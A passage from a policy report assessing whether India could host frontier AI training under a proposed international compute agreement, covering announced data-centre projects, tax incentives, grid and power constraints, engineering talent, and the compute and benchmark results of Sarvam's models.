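The government could give Reliance a reason to host a frontier run, even though the market does not. Jio Platforms already supplies the IndiaAI Mission, so the government could book GPUs from Reliance under a similar contract. The Mission's closest published price is ₹323 an hour for Nvidia's B200, a slightly older chip. At that rate, 22,000 GPUs would cost about ₹1,500 crore for 90 days, a third of the Mission's five-year compute budget. All 60,000 would cost about ₹4,200 crore, nearly the entire budget. India could afford either if the government made it a priority. Reliance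 would have to interrupt its own services for three months or build extra capacity first.

### The other large projects

Most of the other large projects belong to American companies or depend on them as tenants. Google made the biggest commitment to a single site in October 2025, when it promised $15 billion over five years for an AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh on the east coast. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes it as Google's largest investment in India. Google's partners there are the Adani group and the telecom company Airtel. Google calls the site gigawatt-scale, but at Huang's prices $15 billion would fill only 250 to 300 MW with Nvidia equipment. The site could be larger than that because Google's TPUs cost it less and its partners will pay for some of the infrastructure.

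In November 2025 Reliance also signed a memorandum with the state of Andhra Pradesh for a 1 GW data centre and a 6 GW solar project, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre*. The state's chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, called the data centre a twin to Jamnagar. Later that month Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance with the investor Brookfield and the data-centre company Digital Realty, agreed on a 1 GW site in Visakhapatnam. NiftyTrader's *Reliance JV Bets $11B on 1GW Vizag Data Hub* gives the cost as $11 billion and links the site to the same solar project. Adding the two announcements together could therefore count the same data centre twice.

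Meta's lease at Jamnagar is smaller but more definite. According to *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (Reliance Industries, 2026), Reliance will deliver 168 MW within two years of June 2026, with an option to expand. It will design, build and run the data centre and supply the electricity and network connections. Srikanth mentioned a project of this kind in October and said that the customer would pay for the chips. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) attributes such deals to the search for cheaper power and land.

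OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Tata group will start with 100 MW from HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, and may expand to 1 GW. The companies said that running OpenAI's models inside India would shorten response times and meet rules on where data is kept, which are both reasons to build for inference.

Microsoft and Amazon are expanding cloud services that thousands of customers share. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, including in a new group of data centres in Hyderabad that it planned to open in mid-2026. Amazon has promised $12.7 billion for cloud infrastructure in India by 2030. We can't tell from either sum how many AI chips will be in one place.

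Among other Indian owners, Yotta has the plan closest in size to Reliance's first stage. In February 2026 it announced an order for 20,736 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the type used in the GB300, and said they would be running by August. In 90 days they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than six times as many as Yotta's 8,192 H100s. But Nvidia agreed to be a major customer, in a four-year deal worth more than $1 billion. Much of the cluster would therefore run an American company's cloud service, although Yotta would own it.

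AM Intelligence, a newer company from the founders of the renewable-energy firm Greenko, has ordered about 9,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the generation after the GB300. If a system is a single GPU or a board with two, the order comes to about 9,000 or 18,000 GPUs. Even if each were twice as fast as a GB300, they could perform no more than 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a system is a full rack of 72 GPUs, the order comes to about 648,000 GPUs and would need more than a gigawatt of power, which is hard to believe of a new company.

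| Project | Size | Planned date | Agreement or progress | Owner of the chips | Who decides what runs | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 44 MW, then 120 MW | Early 2027; no firm date for the rest | First 44 MW under way, October 2026 | Reliance | Reliance | Mostly inference |
| Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Mid-2028 | Lease agreed, June 2026 | Meta | Meta | Either |
| Google with Adani, Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW | In stages to 2030 | Investment committed, October 2025 | Google | Google and its cloud customers | Either |
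| Digital Connexion, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | 2030 | Memorandum, November 2025 | Probably tenants | Probably tenants | Undecided |
| OpenAI with Tata | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | Unclear | Agreement, February 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI | Mostly inference |
| Microsoft, Hyderabad and elsewhere | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Expansion announced, December 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers | Mostly inference |
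| Amazon, several sites | $12.7 billion | By 2030 | Expansion of existing sites | Amazon | Amazon and its cloud customers | Mostly inference |
| Yotta | 20,736 GPUs, about 40 MW | August 2026 | Order announced, February 2026 | Yotta | Yotta's customers, including Nvidia | Either |
| AM Intelligence | About 9,000 systems | Unclear | Ordered | AM Intelligence | AM Intelligence and its customers | Either |

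If every project reached its full size, India would have more than three gigawatts of AI capacity. Only the Reliance, Yotta and AM Intelligence clusters would clearly have Indian owners. Together, their announced chips and Reliance's first 44 MW would provide about as much training compute as 61,000 to 79,000 GB300s, on the generous assumption about Vera Rubin. That would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's if the chips were in one place, but they belong to three competing companies.

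All of these projects need a large and steady supply of electricity, and nearly all need American chips whose export Washington can restrict.

### Why an American site in India is not Indian capacity

At Meta's site in Jamnagar, Reliance will own the building and control the power, cooling and network connection. Meta will control the chips, the software and the user accounts. Reliance could therefore shut the site down but could not start a training run there. The Indian government would be in much the same position. It can make laws for anything on its territory, cut off electricity and refuse permits, but it could enforce an order to stop more easily than an order to train a model.

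The government could go further and seize the hardware, though how useful this was would depend on the chips. Engineers worldwide know how to use Nvidia's GPUs, so a competent Indian team could probably get a seized cluster working again, but it would have to replace Meta's software and find spare parts without the manufacturer's help. Google's TPUs would be far less useful, because Google designs both the chips and much of the software that runs them, and few people outside the company have operated a large TPU cluster without its help.

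A seizure would also frighten off the investors behind every other project in the table, and India would gain only one cluster, which would immediately start to fall behind newer ones. A government that wanted a frontier model badly enough might accept that in a crisis. In normal times, renting or buying chips would be cheaper.

Foreign companies' sites in India matter more if those companies want to train there. Whether an agreement would allow that depends on how it defines its scope. Under the MIRI draft, an American ban would still bind Meta at Jamnagar, and American officials could demand its records even if India refused to admit inspectors.

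A weaker agreement might cover only data centres on members' territory. Meta could then lawfully move a restricted run from Louisiana to Gujarat. The site would suit this well, since Reliance Industries expects it to serve Meta's infrastructure worldwide, and the distance from America would matter little because training doesn't need to happen near users. With 84,000 GB300s, Meta could complete a run of 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and chips from 2028 would probably do more with the same power. India would then be a haven for restricted training without training a model itself or having access to Meta's.

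A developer could also come from another country outside the agreement, or move its headquarters to India to escape a ban at home. It would probably not get space at the sites of Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which would remain subject to American law, so it would need an Indian landlord. Reliance could be that landlord if it builds its planned gigawatt of capacity, three-quarters of which it intends to rent out. The tenant would still have to bring its own chips or persuade Reliance to buy them, and Reliance would be risking its business with Google, Meta and Nvidia for one customer.

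### What the tax incentives offer

The Indian government is encouraging foreign companies to use data centres in the country. In the budget speech of 1 February 2026, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services to customers worldwide from data centres in India. Sales to customers in India must go through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable.

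The tax holiday removes the risk that Indian tax officials would treat the Indian servers a foreign company uses as a branch of its business and tax part of its worldwide profits. The company can then use Indian data centres to serve customers in Europe or America without bringing that income into the Indian tax system.

Sitharaman also offered a simpler rule for companies that rent from their own Indian subsidiaries. Tax authorities normally check whether the price between two related companies is fair, and disputes can last for years. Under the new "safe harbour" rule, the authorities will accept the price if the subsidiary earns a 15% profit on its costs. A subsidiary that spent ₹100 crore running a data centre would report ₹15 crore in profit and pay about ₹4 crore in tax at the usual rate of roughly 25%.

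To qualify for the tax holiday, the foreign company has to use a data centre that an Indian company owns and operates, though that company can be its own subsidiary. The Indian company is subject to Indian law, so the government could fine it or order it to admit inspectors. But the foreign company still decides what the chips run, so the requirement does not give India their computing time.

Sitharaman designed the incentive for cloud services, and it suits frontier training less well. A training run earns nothing until the developer sells access to the model, perhaps from servers in another country. A developer that trained only for itself would gain less from the exemption than one that rented out computing power. But an exempt cloud company could rent computing power to an AI developer, and the budget speech set no limit on the size of a training run.

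Reliance Industries linked the Meta lease to the government's policy of treating data centres as strategic infrastructure and attracting foreign investment in AI. That policy gives foreign companies a reason to build large clusters in India with or without an international agreement. If the projects go ahead, there would be far more frontier-grade chips in India by the time of any agreement made in 2028 or later than there are now, and most would belong to companies that Washington could regulate.

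## Can India's electricity system supply such a site?

India generates enough electricity for many one-gigawatt data centres, the size that Reliance, Google and Digital Connexion have announced. The difficulty is delivering that much power to one place and maintaining the supply after sunset.

### The national balance

India had 552 GW of generating capacity in July 2026, and demand reached a record 270.8 GW on 21 May, according to IANS's *Power demand doubles in a decade in India* (2026). A data centre drawing 1 GW would have added 0.4% to that peak, and the 120 MW that Reliance plans at Jamnagar would have added 0.04%.

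The reserve is smaller at night, because about 168 GW of the capacity is solar. On the record day, the country was short by 0.18 GW during solar hours and 2.57 GW outside them, and seven states had shortages, Down To Earth reports. One more gigawatt of constant demand would have made the night-time shortage about 40% larger. The strain also lasts beyond summer. Demand returned to 269 GW on 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Beyond generation* (2026), and in December Hindustan Times' *The sun sets, but power demand does not* (2026) described states seeking costly backup power for the evenings. Coal plants supply most of the power at night, and 85 of them had less than a quarter of their required coal stock on 1 October, according to *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (Sivalingam, 2026).

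The Ministry of Power expects peak demand of 364 GW in 2030-31 and more than 380 GW in 2031-32. It told Parliament in July that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW by 2031-32, according to S&P Global. That is nearly double the ministry's March estimate of 13.56 GW, but BTW Media notes that the new figure is the sum of proposals submitted to state authorities. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has a lower forecast of 12 GW for data centres of all kinds by 2030, with AI sites growing from 275 MW in 2025 to about 6.5 GW, according to Energetica India's *India Data Centre Capacity to Reach 12 GW by 2030* (2026). Even that is much faster growth than the International Energy Agency expects worldwide. It forecasts that data centres' global electricity use will double by 2030, according to Business Standard.

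Indian officials are relaxed about data centres' total electricity demand. Ghanshyam Prasad, who chairs the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's power planning body, said in October that data centres now take less than 2 GW, that 24 to 26 GW would still be a small share of demand, and that the CEA had already planned for it (webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 [sic] GW* (2026)). A day earlier, Abhay Karandikar of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, put data centres at about 0.5% of electricity use now and up to 2% over the next decade (webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026)). These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If India's consumption doubled to about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, 2% of it would supply a constant load of only 9 GW. Karandikar's figure makes sense if developers never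 build most of the proposed sites.

### A gigawatt in one place

The CEA is more worried about particular states. Data centres cluster in Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu, and the CEA has told these states to secure enough supply that a sudden surge does not disrupt the whole state, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts*. Outlook Business reports that the CEA also wants states and distribution companies to include data centres in their supply plans.

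Andhra Pradesh, for example, has a little under 4% of India's people. If its share of India's peak demand is similar, its own peak is roughly 10 GW, and the two gigawatt-scale sites announced for Visakhapatnam would raise that by about a fifth.

Such a site also needs its own high-voltage connection. At 33 kilovolts, a common supply voltage for Indian factories, 1 GW requires about 17,500 amps, far more than an ordinary line can carry. At 400 kilovolts, it requires about 1,400 amps, which one large line can carry. The developer therefore needs a substation on the national or state transmission network, and usually a second line in case the first fails. Indian rules let a consumer of 50 MW or more apply to connect directly to the national network.

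Training makes the load harder to manage. The chips all pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. A fault that makes the whole site switch to backup power would remove a gigawatt of demand from the grid at once. On-site batteries can smooth both changes.

### Lines that arrive after the solar farms

India builds transmission lines more slowly than it plans to. *Transmission gaps are beginning to constrain India’s rapid renewables integration* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, finds that the country met about 80% of its annual targets over the past five years. One in four schemes on the national network is at least a year late. Ember blames disputes over land, forest clearances and a shortage of suppliers for long-distance direct-current equipment. In Rajasthan, some lines have had to go underground to protect the Great Indian Bustard,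 a rare bird.

Binit Das reports in *Renewable developers seek Rs 3,000 crore as grid delays mount* that developers can finish a solar farm in 12 to 18 months, while the lines to carry its power take 24 to 36 months or longer. About 12% of India's competitively bid lines completed by March 2026 were on time. Until its line is ready, a new solar farm gets temporary access, which lets it send power only when the grid has room. In May 2026, a third of 54.8 GW of recently completed renewable capacity had only this temporary access.

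When the grid cannot take all the power available, its operator orders plants to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. The two causes are missing transmission lines and coal plants that cannot easily turn down at midday and start up again for the evening. Ember attributes 300 of the 470 gigawatt-hours (GWh) curtailed on the national network between January and March 2026 to missing lines. Of those 300 GWh, the northern grid, mainly Rajasthan, lost 178 GWh, the western grid, particularly Gujarat, lost 122 GWh, and the southern grid lost none.

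The losses then grew. A minister told Parliament that India curtailed 8,133 GWh of solar power between April and June, with the worst month in May, according to Energetica India's *India Curtails 8,133 GWh of Solar Power in April-June Amid Grid Constraints* (2026). Business Standard's *India weighs low-cost loans for RE projects hit by power curbs* (2026) reports that this was 14% of solar output and that some projects could not deliver 70% to 80% of their power. S&P Global (2026) gives only 557 GWh of renewable curtailment for the same months, probably because its figure covers fewer kinds of curtailment. Spread evenly over the three months, the larger figure would have powered 3.7 GW of data centres and the smaller one 0.25 GW.

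Curtailment fell to about 379 GWh in September, 43% below August, according to the research firm JMK's count in Makhana Mornings' *India’s renewable power needs the right time and route to market* (2026). JMK treats days without data as zero, so the true number may be higher.

Delays in building transmission lines mean a longer wait for distant solar power for a data centre near Mumbai or Hyderabad. A site in Gujarat could benefit from the same delays, because it could buy midday power that can't be sent out of the region. Officials are considering steering some data centres towards renewable plants for this reason. However, this surplus is not available after sunset, and a training run needs as much power at night as it does during the day.

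In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a third phase of its Green Energy Corridor programme, worth ₹1.86 trillion. It will pay for 50 GWh of batteries and for transmission lines within states to carry up to 135 GW of renewable power by 2032-33, according to Puja Das in *GEC III*.

### The distribution companies

Most Indian consumers buy electricity from a state distribution company, or discom. Discoms typically charge industry more than the cost of supply so they can charge farmers and poorer households less. Many are short of money, and Policy Circle's *Heatwaves push peak power demand past 270 GW* mentions the added strain on them. A discom would welcome a gigawatt customer that pays the full industrial rate, but it might have to buy expensive evening power to serve that customer.

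Large consumers can buy from another supplier and pay the discom to use its wires. They also pay a surcharge that replaces their contribution to the subsidy, which partly protects the discom's finances but makes switching more expensive. The law exempts captive power, which a consumer generates for itself, from this surcharge. To qualify for the exemption, a plant's users must own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output.

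These charges affect where companies build, but they are very unlikely to stop a frontier training project. Ember estimates that solar power stored in batteries costs ₹7 to ₹8 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, all the electricity for a gigawatt site would cost about $640 million to $730 million a year. That is 1% to 1.5% of the cost of building the site at Jensen Huang's prices, so a developer could outbid almost any other buyer.

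### Power cuts and cooling water

India has avoided major nationwide blackouts in recent years, but grid faults are frequent in its renewable energy regions. Puja Das reports 68 major disturbances between January 2022 and June 2025 in *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances*, mostly in Rajasthan and Gujarat, with losses of up to 7 GW at a time. Solar and wind plants are supposed to stay connected through a brief dip or jump in voltage. Many did not, so one fault could disconnect a large group of them.

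Interruptions do less harm to a training run than to a chatbot service. Developers regularly save the state of the model, and after a power cut they restart from the last saved copy. They could also plan pauses around expected shortages. If a developer stopped for four hours every evening, its chips would sit idle during those hours and a 90-day run would take 108 days.

Water is also a local problem. Deccan Chronicle's *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* (2026) notes that India has no single national framework for data centres' use of energy and water. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 36 million litres a day per gigawatt, enough for about 270,000 city residents at the Indian planning norm of 135 litres per person per day.

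The need for water could decide whether a project goes ahead in a dry inland district. It matters much less on the coast, where Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam both are, because desalinating enough seawater for the site takes roughly half a percent of its electricity. Air-cooled systems need almost no water but use more power on hot days.

### Power built for the site

A developer can avoid much of the wait for the grid by building its own supply. A constant load of 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. Solar panels in a sunny part of India produce about 25% of their maximum output on average over the year (their capacity factor), so each gigawatt of panels yields 6 GWh a day:

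24 GWh ÷ 6 GWh per GW = 4 GW of panels

The panels can power the site directly for about 10 hours a day, and batteries have to supply the other 14. If the batteries lose 15% of the energy put into them, the panels must generate about 26.5 GWh a day, which requires about 4.4 GW of panels.

| | 10,000 H100s (16 MW) | Reliance's first stage (120 MW) | Gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 0.4 GWh | 2.9 GWh | 24 GWh |
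| Solar panels | 0.07 GW | 0.5 GW | 4.4 GW |
| Energy from batteries each night | 0.2 GWh | 1.7 GWh | 14 GWh |
| Water per day, if all cooling is by evaporation | 0.6 million litres | 4.3 million litres | 36 million litres |

The batteries are the harder part. A single gigawatt site would need four batteries the size of the 3.37 GWh one that opened at Khavda in Gujarat in May 2026. That is more than the 10 GWh of storage that Ember estimated could have absorbed most of the renewable power India curtailed in its worst months, according to Power Peak Digest. The example is also based on an average day. In a cloudy monsoon week the site would need wind power, the grid, or generators.

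Reliance Industries plans a larger project in Kutch, the dry district of Gujarat across the gulf from Jamnagar. It says solar farms and batteries across 550,000 acres would eventually generate over 40 TWh a year. Averaged over the year, that is about 4.6 GW, enough for four 1 GW data centres. Reliance says this would meet 3% of India's electricity needs, though at this year's rate of generation it is closer to 2%. The data centres would have to share the electricity with the company's planned production of green hydrogen and ammonia.

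Reliance aims to install up to 55 MW of panels and 150 megawatt-hours of batteries a day. At that peak rate, it could equip the 120 MW first stage in 11 days and a gigawatt site in about three months. Its output so far has been much lower. By June 2026 its factory had made nearly 1 GW of panels, twice what the first stage needs but less than a quarter of what a gigawatt site needs. Its battery factory had not opened, and the transmission line from Kutch to Jamnagar was still under construction. If the line is late, the first chips will have to run on other power.

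American data centres that need power before their grid connection is ready usually generate it from gas. xAI did this when it opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, running gas turbines on the site. Gas is scarcer in India, where gas-fired generation fell by about a quarter in April to June 2026 as conflict in West Asia cut supplies, S&P Global reports. Reliance is better placed than most because its own fields produce nearly 26 million cubic metres a day. Generating a gigawatt would take about 5 million cubic metres a day, which Reliance would have to divert from the city networks, fertiliser plants and power stations that got priority during the crisis.

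The government can still intervene in a site's power supply if the site uses captive power. Puja Das reports in *Unusual peak* that the Ministry of Power issued a directive on 25 September 2026 to all 112 captive coal plants of 50 MW or more. In a shortage, the government could divert a data centre's power to households, or give a favoured training project priority over everyone else.

### How long would the wait be?

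New power lines in India take at least three years, according to experts cited in *India's power demand is surging* (Arasu, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A company that applied for its grid connection on the day it started construction could therefore wait a year or more for power after the building was finished.

That is no worse than the wait in the most crowded part of the United States. Dominion Energy, which supplies the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years. Other American regions are faster, so India has no clear advantage over the United States as a whole.

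Electricity would therefore delay India rather than stop it. It barely constrains a 120 MW cluster, which could already train a model on the scale of Grok 4. A developer starting from nothing should expect to get a gigawatt in about 2030, or sooner if it builds beside existing solar farms and pays for batteries. The government could shorten the wait by clearing land and taking power from other users. Even without batteries, a developer could train during daylight for 10 hours a day and finish a run that would otherwise take 90 days in 216 days, which is within the nine months that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

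### Who would notice?

Nobody could hide a gigawatt site. Its solar panels alone would cover about 80 square kilometres, and commercial satellites could track the construction of its halls, substations and cooling equipment for years before the first training run. If the site drew power from the grid, the grid's operator, Grid Controller of India, would also see the load.

Neither would show what the chips were doing. A flat load with rapid swings suggests training, but batteries can smooth out the swings, and a busy inference site also runs day and night. The Indian state owns the grid operator, so foreign inspectors would get its records only if the government agreed to share them.

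Electricity use would not reveal a small cluster. The 325 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's limit draw half a megawatt, which an ordinary office complex might use. Even Indian officials might miss that. Prasad says the country still needs smart meters so that grid operators can see how much electricity each customer uses.

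## Does India have the engineers and the models to build on?

India has one of the largest software workforces in the world, but very few people in it have worked on a large training run. The largest Indian run with published figures used less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

### Programmers, AI engineers and frontier researchers

India's IT minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the country's IT industry employs 6 million people and earns $300 billion a year, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*. Most of these workers write, test and maintain software for client companies. A training project would need some of their skills to prepare data and keep servers running, but it would need thousands of them at most.

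The industry body Nasscom counted about 416,000 people working in AI and data science in 2022. The number has surely grown since, but it includes a wide range of jobs, and most of these engineers build products on models that someone else trained.

The people who have operated a training run of 10^25 FLOP or more probably number in the hundreds worldwide, nearly all at a dozen or so companies. Their experience matters because large clusters break often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on the 60,000 chips planned for Jamnagar would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. A team has to find each fault, restart the run quickly and notice when a run is going wrong even though it hasn't stopped.

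Many researchers with this background grew up in India and left. The American think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degree. In 2019 nearly all of those who had studied in India had gone abroad, while in 2022 about a fifth had stayed in India. The latest figure is four years old and covers only researchers who publish papers, which frontier companies do less and less.

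India has done little to bring these people home. The government's VAJRA scheme, launched in 2017, invites overseas scientists to spend one to three months a year at an Indian institution. That is enough time to help a university laboratory, but not to run a training project. The talent programmes the minister described to Parliament in July were for people already in India: 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, and an introductory AI course that 26.5 lakh people had completed.

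Young researchers in India also get little practice on large clusters. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis of the IndiaAI Mission's compute subsidies up to October 2026. Most of the money went to model developers. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, about ₹10 crore, and some received ₹18 each. If the ₹10 crore covered 40% of the price of H100s, it would subsidize fewer than 200 of them for a year, shared among all academic users in the country.

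Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru start-up with the Mission's largest known allocation of GPUs, is looking for experienced people abroad. According to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, in July 2026 it announced an office in San Francisco and appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of the French developer Mistral, to advise on its largest models. Hiring people where they live is quicker than persuading them to move. But if the United States joined an agreement, staff in San Francisco would have to obey it.

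### What Sarvam has trained

Sarvam announced two language models in February 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission. "From scratch" means that the parameters started as random numbers, not as a copy of another company's model. Sarvam built its previous model, Sarvam M, by adapting one of Mistral's.

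The chips were presumably the H100s that the Mission allocated to Sarvam. NVIDIA also supplied the software that spread the training across them, and its engineers worked with Sarvam to make the finished models run faster.

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. Most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model uses eight, plus one that is always on, so only 10.3 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, according to Sarvam AI's technical description, *sarvam-105b-fp8*. The smaller model has 2.4 billion active parameters.

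These numbers allow an estimate of the compute used in pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, an active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

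6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The smaller model saw more text, 16 trillion tokens, but took only about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP because fewer of its parameters are active.

| Training run or limit | FLOP | Multiple of Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Prohibition in the MIRI draft | 10^24 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 27 |
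| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 670 |
| Largest runs of late 2026, if the trend held | Over 10^27 | Over 1,300 |

Under the MIRI draft, Sarvam would have needed written approval for both runs, and the larger one came close to the size the draft bans. The estimate leaves out Sarvam's later training of the models, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If that later training added more than about a third to the compute, the total would exceed 10^24.

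Sarvam had enough chips for a much bigger model. Its 4,096 H100s could have finished the larger model's pre-training in a little over five days at 40% of their peak speed, and the Mission allocated them for six months. Pre-training both models would have taken about 4% of what the chips could do in that time, compared with the 10% to 23% that Denain and Wu found for final runs at other companies. Sarvam may have had less compute than this suggests, because the chips could have arrived in stages or run well below 40%, and it also needed some for failed experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Still, a shortage of chips was probably not the only thing that kept the model small. A team doing this for the first time has good reasons to start with a model small enough that a failed run would not be a serious setback.

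Sarvam's next model should be larger. In July its co-founder Pratyush Kumar promised a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, also trained from scratch in India. He said it would be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. A recent model of about that size from the Chinese company Xiaomi has 42 billion active parameters. If Sarvam's has a similar number and trains on 12 to 30 trillion tokens, it will need 3 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is several times the MIRI limit but about 1% of Grok 4's compute. The same 4,096 H100s could train it in three to eight weeks.

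### How good are the models?

In Sarvam's own tests, its 105-billion-parameter model beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size from Z.ai, on most tasks. Sarvam also compared it with larger models from the spring of 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It was ahead on several mathematics tests but behind both at fixing software bugs.

Independent testing ranked the models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports scores on an index that combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and tool use. The larger Sarvam model scored 18 and the smaller one 12. GLM-4.5-Air, which is about seven months older than Sarvam's models, scored 23, and OpenAI's open-weight model of similar size scored 33. The larger Sarvam model was slightly better than GLM-4.5-Air at multi-step tasks that use tools, but it completed only 1.5% of a set of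 hard command-line tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also often made up an answer when it should have declined to give one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the index at the end of April 2026 with a score of 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, both Chinese, scored 54. Sarvam's score in April was 30% of GPT-5.5's. An unnamed official had claimed in November that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The index doesn't strictly measure capacity, but it is hard to see which broad test would give 80%.

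Indian languages are the exception. In Sarvam's comparisons across 22 of them, its larger model beat its rivals about 90% of the time. Sarvam wrote the test, which started from only 110 English prompts, and used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The result is still plausible. The company devoted a substantial part of its training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces fewer of them for Indian scripts, which makes each answer cheaper and faster.

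Sarvam released an upgrade of the 105-billion-parameter model on 22 November. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) cites a user's post on X in which the model averaged 73.9 over eight tests for conversational assistants, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Sarvam itself places the model in the "Flash-Lite" class, the small, cheap models that companies sell alongside their best ones, and it is a long way from the frontier. It is a good product for India, at ₹25 per million tokens of output, less than a fifth of the price of Google's model.

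### BharatGen, Chariot-1 and the rest

The Mission has approved 20 models from 12 developers. BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released several multilingual models. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) lists the main launches at February's summit as those by BharatGen, Sarvam and the speech company Gnani.ai. But the ministry's descriptions of BharatGen's models omit the training data, the chips and any comparison with other models, so their compute can't be estimated in the same way as Sarvam's.

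The ministry launched the newest models, Chariot-1, on 26 November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, pre-trained a language model and a speech model from scratch in India. The launch statement, as IANS relays it, includes no parameter count, token count, number of chips or independent test results.

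Chariot does describe two research ideas. One is a shared alphabet that reduces 1,012 characters in 12 Indian scripts to 350 letters, so that a model can apply what it learns in Hindi to a related language in a different script. Chariot reports that this improves results in Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same compute. The other is a way of training three sizes of model together, for data centres, laptops and phones, which it reports is 62% faster than training them separately. Both ideas save compute, which a company with few chips has good reason to work on, but neither is aimed at general capability.

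Other developers have released a video model and some small specialised ones, such as ZenteiQ's Dhir models with 2 and 5 billion parameters. Five more companies plan releases over the next 12 to 15 months. Krutrim, an earlier developer, trained a model from scratch and became the first Indian AI start-up with a valuation above $1 billion, but it now sells cloud computing and a consumer assistant. If India trains a model near the frontier in the next two years, Sarvam is the most likely of these developers to do it.

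### Sarvam's money and the row over Chinese models

Sarvam raised $345 million in two rounds in 2026, 87% of the funding for start-ups building AI for Indian languages, according to Avik Das's *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*. The other start-ups raised $54 million in total. Sarvam's investors include Nvidia and the Indian IT company HCLTech, and it was valued at $1.5 billion in April.

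That is a large sum for an Indian AI company but a very small one for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every three days between July and September 2026. A single training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $530 million on H100s rented at $1.50 an hour each, not counting any experiments beforehand.

The Indian government is becoming a part-owner of Sarvam. In return for subsidised GPUs, the company gave it debentures (loan certificates) that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June that the shares would amount to 1% to 2% of the company, worth $15 million to $30 million at the April valuation. A stake that small won't let the government tell Sarvam what to train, and it has far more influence through the GPUs it allocates and the models it buys.

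In November, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai alongside its own, all on servers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reported that many Indians online were angry that the country's best-known champion of AI independence was selling Chinese models. The timing made the anger worse, because Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned that same week that dependence on foreign models could make India a digital colony, as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported.

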